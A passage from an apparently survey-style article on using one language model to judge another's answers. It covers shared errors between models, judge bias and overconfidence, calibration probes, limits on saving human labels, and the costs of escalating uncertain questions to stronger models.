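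A fairer test would compare two equally accurate judges on the same generator's answers, one judge from the generator's family and one from outside it. The averages that Lu and colleagues report don't isolate that comparison.

Their results do suggest another advantage of a separate judge, which is that it might find mistakes the solver can't find itself. Some models check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from judging their finished answers, probably because they had already corrected the mistakes they were able to find.

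It is hard to tell whether a second reviewer helps because it is stronger or because it is different. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better on its own than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different developer's model was not enough to improve the review.

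### When models of similar size disagree

The clearest evidence that difference matters comes from models of roughly equal ability. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, to try to catch errors that a generator repeats every time it answers. Self-consistency and semantic entropy miss these errors.

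Their method compares the generator's answers with one another and with the other models' answers:

$$\text{disagreement} = \text{similarity within the generator} - \text{similarity to other models}$$

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. If a generator always answers "Alfred Wallace", its answers are identical and the first term is 1. Suppose three of four other models answer "Charles Darwin" and one answers "Alfred Wallace". If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the second term is 0.25 and the disagreement is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If all four had answered "Alfred Wallace", the disagreement would be 0 and the error would go unnoticed. The actual method replaces these 0s and 1s with a graded measure of similarity in meaning.

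The researchers pooled answers from ten tasks and looked at the 5% on which the generators were most consistent. In this group, disagreement with a second model of similar size was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is direct evidence that such a model can expose some confident errors.

They then added disagreement to the generator's own inconsistency and compared the combined score with inconsistency alone. Both scores used ten answers per question: two from each of the five models for the combined score, and ten from the generator for inconsistency alone. The combined score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Gains were small on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

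The effect on a system that abstains was smaller. When the system answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the best scores, its accuracy was 69.2% with the combined score and 66.2% with inconsistency alone. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 70.2% with the combined score and 69.0% with inconsistency alone. On TruthfulQA, the combined score was slightly worse, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was most useful on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.72. If only the generator gets a question right, the other models will disagree with it and make its answer look wrong. The method depends on models giving similar answers when they are right and different answers when they are wrong, so it did poorly on summaries, where good answers can differ in content.

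When Mistral-7B was the generator and was compared with only one other model, even a model less than half its size improved the AUROC. But on TriviaQA, larger and more capable models improved it more, which fits the relationship between capability gap and AUROC on the same test.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also supports using other models. On seven benchmarks, choosing among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers by agreement among models from other families worked better than having DeepSeek-V3.2 choose. Some of the advantage may come from having more opinions, since this compares a panel with a single model. But models share errors, so the extra opinions add less information than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

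### Smaller judges can sometimes do better

A judge may not need to know more than the generator if its role is to test the generator's reasoning. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the judge challenges the generator's answer, and the generator has to defend the claims behind it. On graduate-level chemistry questions, GPT-5.4-mini was much smaller than the generator it challenged, but every answer that survived its challenges was right. Gemini Flash-Lite was a poor judge because it accepted any reply that sounded confident.

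Size can also matter less when the judge is given all the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 real claims, along with the evidence fact-checkers had collected, mixed with irrelevant passages. A model with 9 billion parameters classified 186 claims correctly, while a model from the same family with 27 billion classified 156 correctly. The larger model declined to decide far more often, and was no more accurate when it did decide.

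These models were assessing claims written by people, but a second experiment was closer to judging another model's work. Two models picked out quotations for and against each claim, and a third, the auditor, decided what each quotation showed. A program then used the quotations that passed to reach a verdict or abstain. Using a larger auditor or one from another family did not make the verdicts more accurate. They were right 77% to 81% of the time in every arrangement.

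A larger model usually knows more facts, but that advantage shrinks when the relevant facts are supplied. How readily a judge accepts an answer or declines to decide can then matter more than its size or developer. This is only one set of claims, but it is a good reason to test judges on the actual task instead of choosing the largest.

### Which explanation fits which task?

For short factual questions, the judge's strength is a better explanation for its success than its difference from the generator, because a judge that has never learned the fact can't recognize the right answer. Disagreement with a model of similar size can still reveal that the generator is guessing, because wrong guesses tend to differ, but it doesn't show which model is right.

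On multiple-choice questions, the judge needs to be accurate, but it doesn't need to be much more accurate than the generator. Two models that are each right 70% of the time can usefully check each other if they fail on different questions. Failing on different questions matters more in such pairs, since neither model knows much more than the other.

In maths and logic, the judge's strength and its difference from the generator both matter. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on these problems than on factual ones, but even simple checking takes some ability. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models filter their own solutions to small sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% for the 72-billion-parameter model and hardly changed for models with 7 billion or fewer. Once a judge can solve most of the problems, reasoning differently from the generator becomes more valuable, because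 the judge is then less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes.

For most tasks, it therefore makes sense to choose the judge that is most accurate on similar questions, and if two are about equally accurate, to prefer one from a different family than the model being judged. On the hardest problems, these rules may not help much, because the judge can't distinguish a right solution from a convincing wrong one.

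## Which errors does a stronger judge miss?

A stronger judge mainly misses errors it shares with the generator. It can also misjudge answers to questions it can't answer itself, and it can be as overconfident about its verdicts as the generator is about its answers. The strongest models have no stronger judge, and there is a mathematical limit on how much a weaker judge can help measure their accuracy.

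### Shared errors limit what a judge can catch

Suppose the generator wrongly answers "Alfred Wallace" and the judge, working alone, gives the same answer. A program that compares the two answers will accept the mistake. Cross-model perplexity fails too, because the judge gives "Alfred Wallace" a high probability.

If the judge works by comparing answers, the share of the generator's errors it catches is

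$$1 - P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{generator wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Suppose the generator gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The judge also gets 20 of those 40 wrong, and on 12 of the 20 it gives the same wrong answer as the generator. The judge misses those 12 errors and catches the other 28, or 70% of the 40. Perplexity can sometimes do better, because the judge may be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but it can't help when the judge is confident in the shared mistake.

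### How often do models make the same mistake?

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Each model answered every question several times, and Ding used its most common answer.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Rate expected by chance | p-value |
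|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The chance rates account for models favoring some letters over others. GPT-4.1, for example, rarely chose D, and two models that both avoid D will match more often by chance. The result for Opus is not statistically significant, but a test with only 12 questions could easily miss a real effect.

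GPT-4.1 got about half of the GPQA questions in the audit wrong, which would be roughly 24 of these 46. Comparing its answers with Opus's would therefore miss about a quarter of its errors, and comparing them with Sonnet's would miss about two fifths. When the models shared a wrong answer, an average of about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's agreed on it, so self-consistency would not have flagged most of these errors either.

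All four models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong, but the answer key may be wrong on some of them. On one, every model chose D and the key lists B. An incorrect key makes right answers look like shared errors, so the true rate of shared errors may be lower.

Larger studies also find many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair among 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

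More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The MMLU regression that Kim and colleagues report predicts these rates for models from different companies:

| Accuracy of the two models | Same answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 74% |
| One above and one below | 58% |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 52% |

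A strong judge is therefore more likely to repeat a strong generator's mistakes than a weak generator's. Sharing a company added only 2 percentage points on MMLU. On the other set of questions, sharing a company and sharing a base architecture each added about 7 points, and accuracy mattered less.

Some of the increase with accuracy may come from faulty answer keys. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so faulty keys account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

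Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models choose the same option when each draws an answer from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that chance would be if the models were independent. Suppose each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Independent models would agree on the right option 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on a wrong one 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time,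 CAPA is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the rise.

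Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they all make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

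### A judge can fail without sharing the error

Gorbett and Jana's worst result was on TriviaQA with a passage, where Qwen-7B's perplexity was worse than guessing at identifying the errors of Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate. They attribute this to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. However, the perplexity calculation may have been faulty, and two other results also suggest that shared errors are not the full explanation.

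Qwen's entropy on the same answers predicted Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.766, so it tended to be higher where Mistral was wrong. If Qwen had strongly learned the same errors, its entropy would have been low on those answers too.

Qwen's perplexity also failed to separate OLMo-7B's right answers from its wrong ones on this test, even though Qwen was 13 points more accurate. Comparing Qwen's own answers with OLMo's did detect the errors, with an AUROC of 0.849. Qwen evidently gave different answers to most of the questions OLMo got wrong, but its perplexity on OLMo's answers didn't reflect that disagreement.

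A very small capability gap is still a warning sign. Four of Gorbett and Jana's pairs had a gap of one point or less, and in all four the generator's entropy had a higher AUROC than the judge's perplexity. But Mistral was the generator in three of them, so the cause could be specific to Mistral. One way to find out is to have the judge answer some of the questions itself. If its answers often differ from the generator's wrong ones, the problem is the scoring method, and comparing answers may work better.

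### Judges that cannot answer the question

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one and the wrong one sounds plausible. Krumdick and colleagues studied this in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 model responses that people had marked, including answers to new finance questions. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a good human-written reference answer greatly improved their agreement with the human markers.

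A question in the *No Free Labels* dataset on Hugging Face shows why a reference answer helps. It asks for a comparison of three accounting methods for reporting one company's ownership of another. A judge that hasn't learned the methods can't tell whether a fluent explanation mixes them up, but it can check the explanation against a correct one. The reference supplies the knowledge that a stronger judge would otherwise bring, but a person has to write a reference for every question.

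Judges may also struggle to grade specialist exam questions they can't answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. This fits the concern, but the model may also have applied the marking criteria differently.

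The hardest problems in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where stronger judges did little better than weaker ones, may be another example.

### When is a judge's preference deserved?

Models often rate their own answers above those of other models. A strong judge may do this because its answers are better, but it is biased if it scores them above equally good answers from another model. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

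Goel and colleagues ran this kind of test on answers from models similar to the judge. They gave 39 models 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Separately from the judges' marks, the researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

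As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% compared with 41%. Across models, the correlation between a judge's scores and a model's similarity to the judge averaged 0.84.

Some of that preference was deserved, because the models most similar to a strong judge were often accurate. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but was statistically significant for all nine judges. The control is imperfect, since a model may be better or worse at free-text answers than its multiple-choice accuracy suggests. The result is also only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to the judge without changing the model's abilities.

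Shared errors can produce this kind of favoritism even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Kim and colleagues used each judge's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for other models. The judge never read their text, so style could not affect the marks. Judges still overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially some from the same company as the judge, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had given the same one.

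The same method understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, a weak model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others, and a strong model gets all 80 right plus 10 others. Suppose also that when a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | True score | Right, and matches the judge | Wrong, and matches the judge | Score from the judge |
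|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Strong model | 90 | 80 | 6 | 86 |

The judge's marks reduce the difference between the two models' scores from 30 points to 14. The strong model loses credit for the 10 questions that only it got right, and both models gain credit for errors they share with the judge.

OwnYourAI's summary adds that human-written references reduced judges' preference for their own answers. This would make sense if judges preferred those answers partly because they made the same errors when judging as when answering, since a correct reference lets a judge recognize a mistake it would otherwise repeat.

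### The judge can be overconfident too

A judge's verdict is an answer like any other, and the judge's confidence in it can be wrong. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is right and the other is subtly wrong. The judges picked the better response and stated their confidence. These are some of the results:

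| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 0.570 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.95 |

Judges show the same pattern as generators. Accuracy plus ECE was between 0.82 and 0.95 for 13 of the 14 models, which suggests that average confidence stayed high regardless of the judge's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, at 0.70. When Tian and colleagues used token probabilities instead of stated confidence for GPT-4o, the results were no better, with an ECE of 0.45.

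The lowest accuracies are odd because they fall below the 50% expected from picking at random between two responses. The researchers may have counted unreadable or inconsistent verdicts as wrong. If so, part of the measured overconfidence comes from unusable verdicts.

With a judge, users therefore have to ask whether the judge's confidence is justified, rather than the generator's. This is still an improvement if the judge is right more often. Suppose both models are always 90% confident, but the generator's answers are right 40% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time. Both are overconfident, the generator by 50 percentage points and the judge by 10. If the judge's verdicts were also right only 40% of the time, its overconfidence would be 50 points too.

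People can also calibrate one judge and use it on many generators. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did this with linear probes, simple classifiers like the one Alves and Vermeersch trained on a generator's hidden states. Each judge reasoned in writing, stated its uncertainty and gave a verdict. The probe then estimated the chance that the verdict was right. The researchers trained the probes to minimize the Brier score on response pairs with known verdicts, from a collection of about 23,000.

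They then tested the probes on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, an easier test that focuses more on chat. The table gives the ECE for three of the judges:

| Judge | JudgeBench, stated confidence | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated confidence | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

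The probes lowered the ECE on JudgeBench but raised it on RewardBench, including for three judges that had extra training for the role. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges were usually right on RewardBench, so their high stated confidence happened to match their accuracy, while the probes were too cautious. A system that used the probes to send uncertain cases to a person would therefore send more than it needs to, which takes more time but lets fewer errors through.

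Probes took about a tenth of the computation needed to sample ten verdicts and measure how far they agreed. But training them still requires answers labelled to show which verdicts are right, and those labels may not carry over fully from one generator to another. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and generator against correct answers, since the judge's error rate depends on which generator's answers it is marking. Judges are less likely to reject a strong generator's errors, so a judge calibrated on weak models' answers is likely to be overconfident about a strong model's.

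### How many human labels can a judge save?

Labelled answers are also the usual way to correct a judge's marks when measuring a model's accuracy. Without this correction, a better model can get a lower score. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, for a total of 85, and model B gets those 80 and 15 others right, for a total of 95. Model A repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes and model B repeats only 5, so the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the ranking always reverses on yes-or-no questions if the models get everything right that the judge does.

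A method called prediction-powered inference removes the bias on average. A judge marks many answers, and people mark a small sample of answers that the judge has marked too:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{judge's average mark} + \text{average of (human mark} - \text{judge's mark)}$$

The judge's average comes from the large set, and the correction comes from the small sample. If the judge gives a model 72% but its scores in the sample average 12 points above the human ones, the estimate is 60%. The correction is uncertain because the sample is small, so the best version of the method gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate poorly with the human ones.

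Dorner and colleagues calculate how many extra human labels the judge's marks are worth. With the best weighting and unlimited marks from the judge, the number of human labels is in effect multiplied by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it uses only right-or-wrong marks and knows nothing else about the questions.

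They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. In that case $\tau$ is at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a judge marks 80 of the 100 correctly. If the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers but also 20 right ones, half of its rejections are mistakes. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.375 and $\tau$ is 1.6, so 100 human labels are worth 160. If the judge instead accepts everything, its marks are still 80% correct, but they contain no information, so 100 labels are worth 100. A judge can therefore agree with people often without saving any labels.

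On MMLU, $\tau$ stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3-70B, a weaker model. It exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, $\tau$ never reached 2 with GPT-4 as the judge.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues scored each MMLU answer by the probability Llama-3.1-405B gave to the chosen option, which is the inverse of its cross-model perplexity. This pushed $\tau$ slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge, but not for stronger models. They also prove that $\tau$ cannot exceed 2 for prediction-powered inference with such scores if the recalibrated judge is no better at its task than the model is.

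The limit loosens as the judge gets stronger. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum for prediction-powered inference rises from 2 to 4, so the result is not a reason to avoid using a strong model to judge a weak one. The limit also applies to estimates of a model's average accuracy, so a judge of similar ability can still flag some individual errors.

A judge helps least with the strongest models. Any judge is likely to be weaker than they are or about equally strong, so measuring their accuracy will usually take at least half as many human labels as without a judge. If the judge is another leading model, it is also more likely to share their mistakes.

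Knowing more about the judge might help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers in the estimate. If researchers can put bounds on those rates in advance, they have information that the methods in Dorner and colleagues' proof lack, but the estimate then depends on those bounds being correct.

The limit also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A weaker model may be unable to solve a sudoku puzzle but still be able to check that no number repeats in any row, column or box of a finished grid. Its judgments can then be right more often than the stronger model's answers.

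## When is a second model worth its cost?

A second model is worth its cost if it catches enough errors and costs less than having it answer every question. Many systems save money by calling the strong model only when the weak model's confidence is low, but this leaves the weak model's confident errors unchecked.

### Why not let the strong model answer?

If a strong model has to read every answer, it could answer the questions instead. How much more that costs depends mainly on the length of the answers. Gorbett and Jana compare several methods with a single reading pass, which is all that cross-model perplexity and P(True) need. Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer:

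| Method | Cost relative to one reading pass |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the answer once | 1 |
| Judge writes its own answer | 1 to $T$ |
| Judge writes a rating or critique | about 10 to 100 |
| Generator writes ten more answers, for semantic entropy | 10 to 10$T$, plus the comparison |

Companies that sell access to models charge more for writing tokens than for reading them, because a model has to write one token at a time. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume that writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, in line with commercial prices.

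If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, having the strong model read a 100-token question and a 250-token solution costs 350 units, while having it write a solution of the same length costs 100 + 4 × 250 = 1,100. If the answer is a single letter, reading costs 101 units and writing costs 104, so the strong model might as well answer the question itself.

Cross-model perplexity worked best on multiple-choice questions, where it saves almost no money, and worked much less well on maths solutions, where it could save more. It would also save money on multiple-choice questions if the strong model normally reasoned at length before choosing a letter, but a single pass would lose the benefit of that reasoning.

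Perplexity also requires the judge's token probabilities. Burleigh (2026) notes in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that Anthropic's interface does not provide them and that OpenAI disables them for its reasoning models. Users of those models have to pay for written output instead.

### Passing on the uncertain questions

In escalation, the weak model answers every question first, and the system sends the questions with the lowest-confidence answers to a strong model. The saving comes from not running the strong model on the rest.

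Nguyen tested this on MMLU-Pro with three small models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the cloud model, using average token log-probability to decide which questions to send to the cloud model. The last two columns are calculated from Nguyen's averages, not measured. The figures for random selection lie on a straight line between the small models' accuracy and the cloud model's.

| Share sent to the cloud | Accuracy, least confident sent first | Accuracy, random questions sent | Extra right answers per 100 questions in the latest fifth sent |
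|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% | – |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 47.5 |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 52.5 |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% | 46.5 |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 45.0 |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 23.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a better model more often. Using confidence to choose which questions go to the cloud adds only 0.9 points when 20% are sent and 3.6 points when 60% are.

A better score could add much more. The small models get 64.2% of the questions wrong, and the cloud model must answer at least two thirds of those correctly to reach its overall accuracy of 78.7%. If the system could recognize every error, sending 20% of the questions to the cloud model would raise accuracy to at least about 49%.

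Escalation also gains less when both models struggle with the same questions. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves that for two models, the average gain over random escalation, across all possible shares sent, is

$$\Gamma_{\text{weak}} - \Gamma_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \Gamma = \pi(1-\pi)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is a model's accuracy and AUROC measures how well the weak model's confidence predicts whether that model is right. The second term is subtracted because there is little point in passing on a question that the strong model will also get wrong.

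In Nguyen's experiment, log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.68 for the small models' own answers, so the first term is about 4.2 percentage points, but the gain in the table averages only about 2.3 points. The difference implies that the small models' confidence also predicted the cloud model's errors, with an AUROC of roughly 0.61, and that this removed almost half of the potential gain.

Escalation can still be a good use of a limited budget. Across five tests and nine confidence scores, Bouchard found that the best pair of models was 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third model usually lowered accuracy slightly and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

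### Confident errors stay where they are

In Nguyen's last row, which covers the fifth of questions where the small models were most confident, the cloud model would have answered 23 more questions per 100 correctly. The small models must therefore have been wrong on at least 23% of these questions. Even a system that escalated the other 80% to the cloud model would return those errors to users.

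A fixed cutoff can make this much worse. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, then sent questions to a 32-billion-parameter model whenever the small model's average token probability was below 0.69. The system sent none of 500 hard maths problems to the large model, so its accuracy stayed at 57.6%, compared with 69.0% for the large model.

The score separated correct from incorrect answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.64 across all the tests. Sending the least confident fifth of answers to the second model would have caught some errors. A fixed probability cutoff would have been less reliable because it depends on calibration, and the probabilities were too high.

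Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model to state a confidence close to its success rate over eight attempts at the same question. It handed 59.9% of the hard problems to the large model, and the system reached 67.5% accuracy. But this saved only 6.7% of the large model's cost, because both models run on every question handed over. The savings were larger on other tests, at 21.5% for maths and 16.8% for other subjects.

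Another version sent 72.5% of the hard problems to the large model and cost 2.5% more than using the large model alone. The small model's answers cost 23% as much as the large model's, so the system should have saved money as long as it sent fewer than about 77% of the problems. It lost money at 72.5% because the problems it sent needed longer answers than average.

A cheaper first model with a good confidence score can save far more. Burleigh tested pairs of models on 2,100 decisions about whether students had explained a maths concept correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each explanation and passed its least confident decisions to Claude Opus 4.6. The pair cost 76% less than Opus alone and agreed with human markers almost as well (a chance-corrected score of 0.802, compared with 0.819). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three confidence values, nearly all close to 100%, and no cutoff let its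 pair match the larger model.

### Letting the judge decide what to pass on

Cross-model perplexity can reach confident errors because the judge reads every answer. If an answer surprises it, the system has the judge write its own. Gorbett and Jana measure how well this works by the share of the accuracy gap it closes. If the weak model's accuracy is $a_w$, the strong model's is $a_s$, and the system's is $a(c)$ when it passes on a share $c$ of the questions, then

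$$\text{PGR}(c) = \frac{a(c) - a_w}{a_s - a_w}$$

APGR is the share of the gap closed, averaged over all values of $c$. A caption in the paper puts random routing at 0, but the formula gives about 0.5, because passing on a random 20% of questions closes 20% of the gap, a random 60% closes 60%, and the average over all shares is one half. Nguyen's table gives an APGR of about 0.55.

These are the averages for pairs whose accuracies differ by more than 5 points:

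| Test | APGR, generator's entropy | APGR, judge's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.546 | 0.803 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.665 | 0.668 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.626 | 0.681 |
| GSM8K | 0.583 | 0.628 |

The improvement on MMLU is large. OLMo-7B's entropy gave an APGR of 0.486, no better than random, while Qwen-7B's perplexity on the same answers gave 0.914.

But APGR counts only the questions passed on, not the cost of having the judge read every answer. On MMLU, reading costs almost as much as answering, so the system could use Qwen-7B's answers instead. On GSM8K, reading costs less than answering, but perplexity is only slightly better than the generator's entropy for choosing which problems to pass on.

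In the earlier example, reading a solution cost 350 units and writing one cost 1,100. Even if the weak model were free, the system would save money only if it escalated fewer than about 68% of the questions. If the judge wrote its own answer every time, the system would save nothing, as Gorbett and Jana point out.

### Can a weak model learn when to ask for help?

Self-REF trains the weak model to mark its own answers as confident or unconfident. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) had the model answer questions with known answers, then added a "confident" marker to its right answers and an "unconfident" marker to its wrong ones. Training on these examples taught it to write the "unconfident" marker after a wrong answer, but not to produce the wrong answer itself, so that it would not become more likely to repeat it.

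The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" marker divided by the combined probability of both markers. With this score, Llama-3-8B had to send only 39% of MMLU questions to Llama-3-70B to match the larger model's accuracy. A fine-tuned model using ordinary token probabilities had to send 90%.

Training on answers graded as right or wrong can make some confident errors look uncertain, so the system passes those questions to the large model, but it still misses others. In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, the small model answered a question about computer registers wrongly and labeled its answer as confident. The large model could answer the question correctly, but the system never sent it there.

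The markers also worked less well on questions from a different set than the training questions. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a science test instead, it had to send 70% of MMLU questions to the larger model to match that model's performance.

### Checking only the uncertain answers

A system can also save money by calling the judge only when the generator's answers partly disagree. In *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes ten answers to each question. The system accepts the answer if nearly all ten agree and rejects it if they disagree widely. For cases in between, the judge writes ten answers of its own, and the system checks how well they match the generator's.

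But if the generator makes the same mistake in all ten answers, the judge is never called.

The savings are also modest. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, Xue and colleagues needed to call it on 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the test, to get 95% of the largest improvement in AUROC. They could get 70% of the improvement by calling it on 40% to 49% of questions. When the judge was weaker than the generator, an intermediate number of calls worked best, and checking more answers beyond that point could make the results worse.

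A cheap judge can go first, leaving uncertain cases to a more expensive model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities and writes no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6. When JEV was unsure which of two responses was better, the system sent the pair to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

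On two harder sets of questions, JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The combined system still matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

JEV made between 12% and 21% of its errors on response pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9, so a system that accepted every verdict at or above that level would keep those errors. A second judge might not catch them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also tested JEV and found that other judges were most likely to repeat its errors when JEV was most confident. On rating-scale tests, they repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of the errors in its top confidence band.

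### Random audits of confident answers

A system that escalates only uncertain questions can still have someone check a random sample of the confident answers. The sample has to be random because selecting by the generator's confidence would again leave confident errors unchecked. Rules that certify an error rate also focus on accepted answers because, as *Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out, passing a question on does not itself commit the system to a wrong answer.

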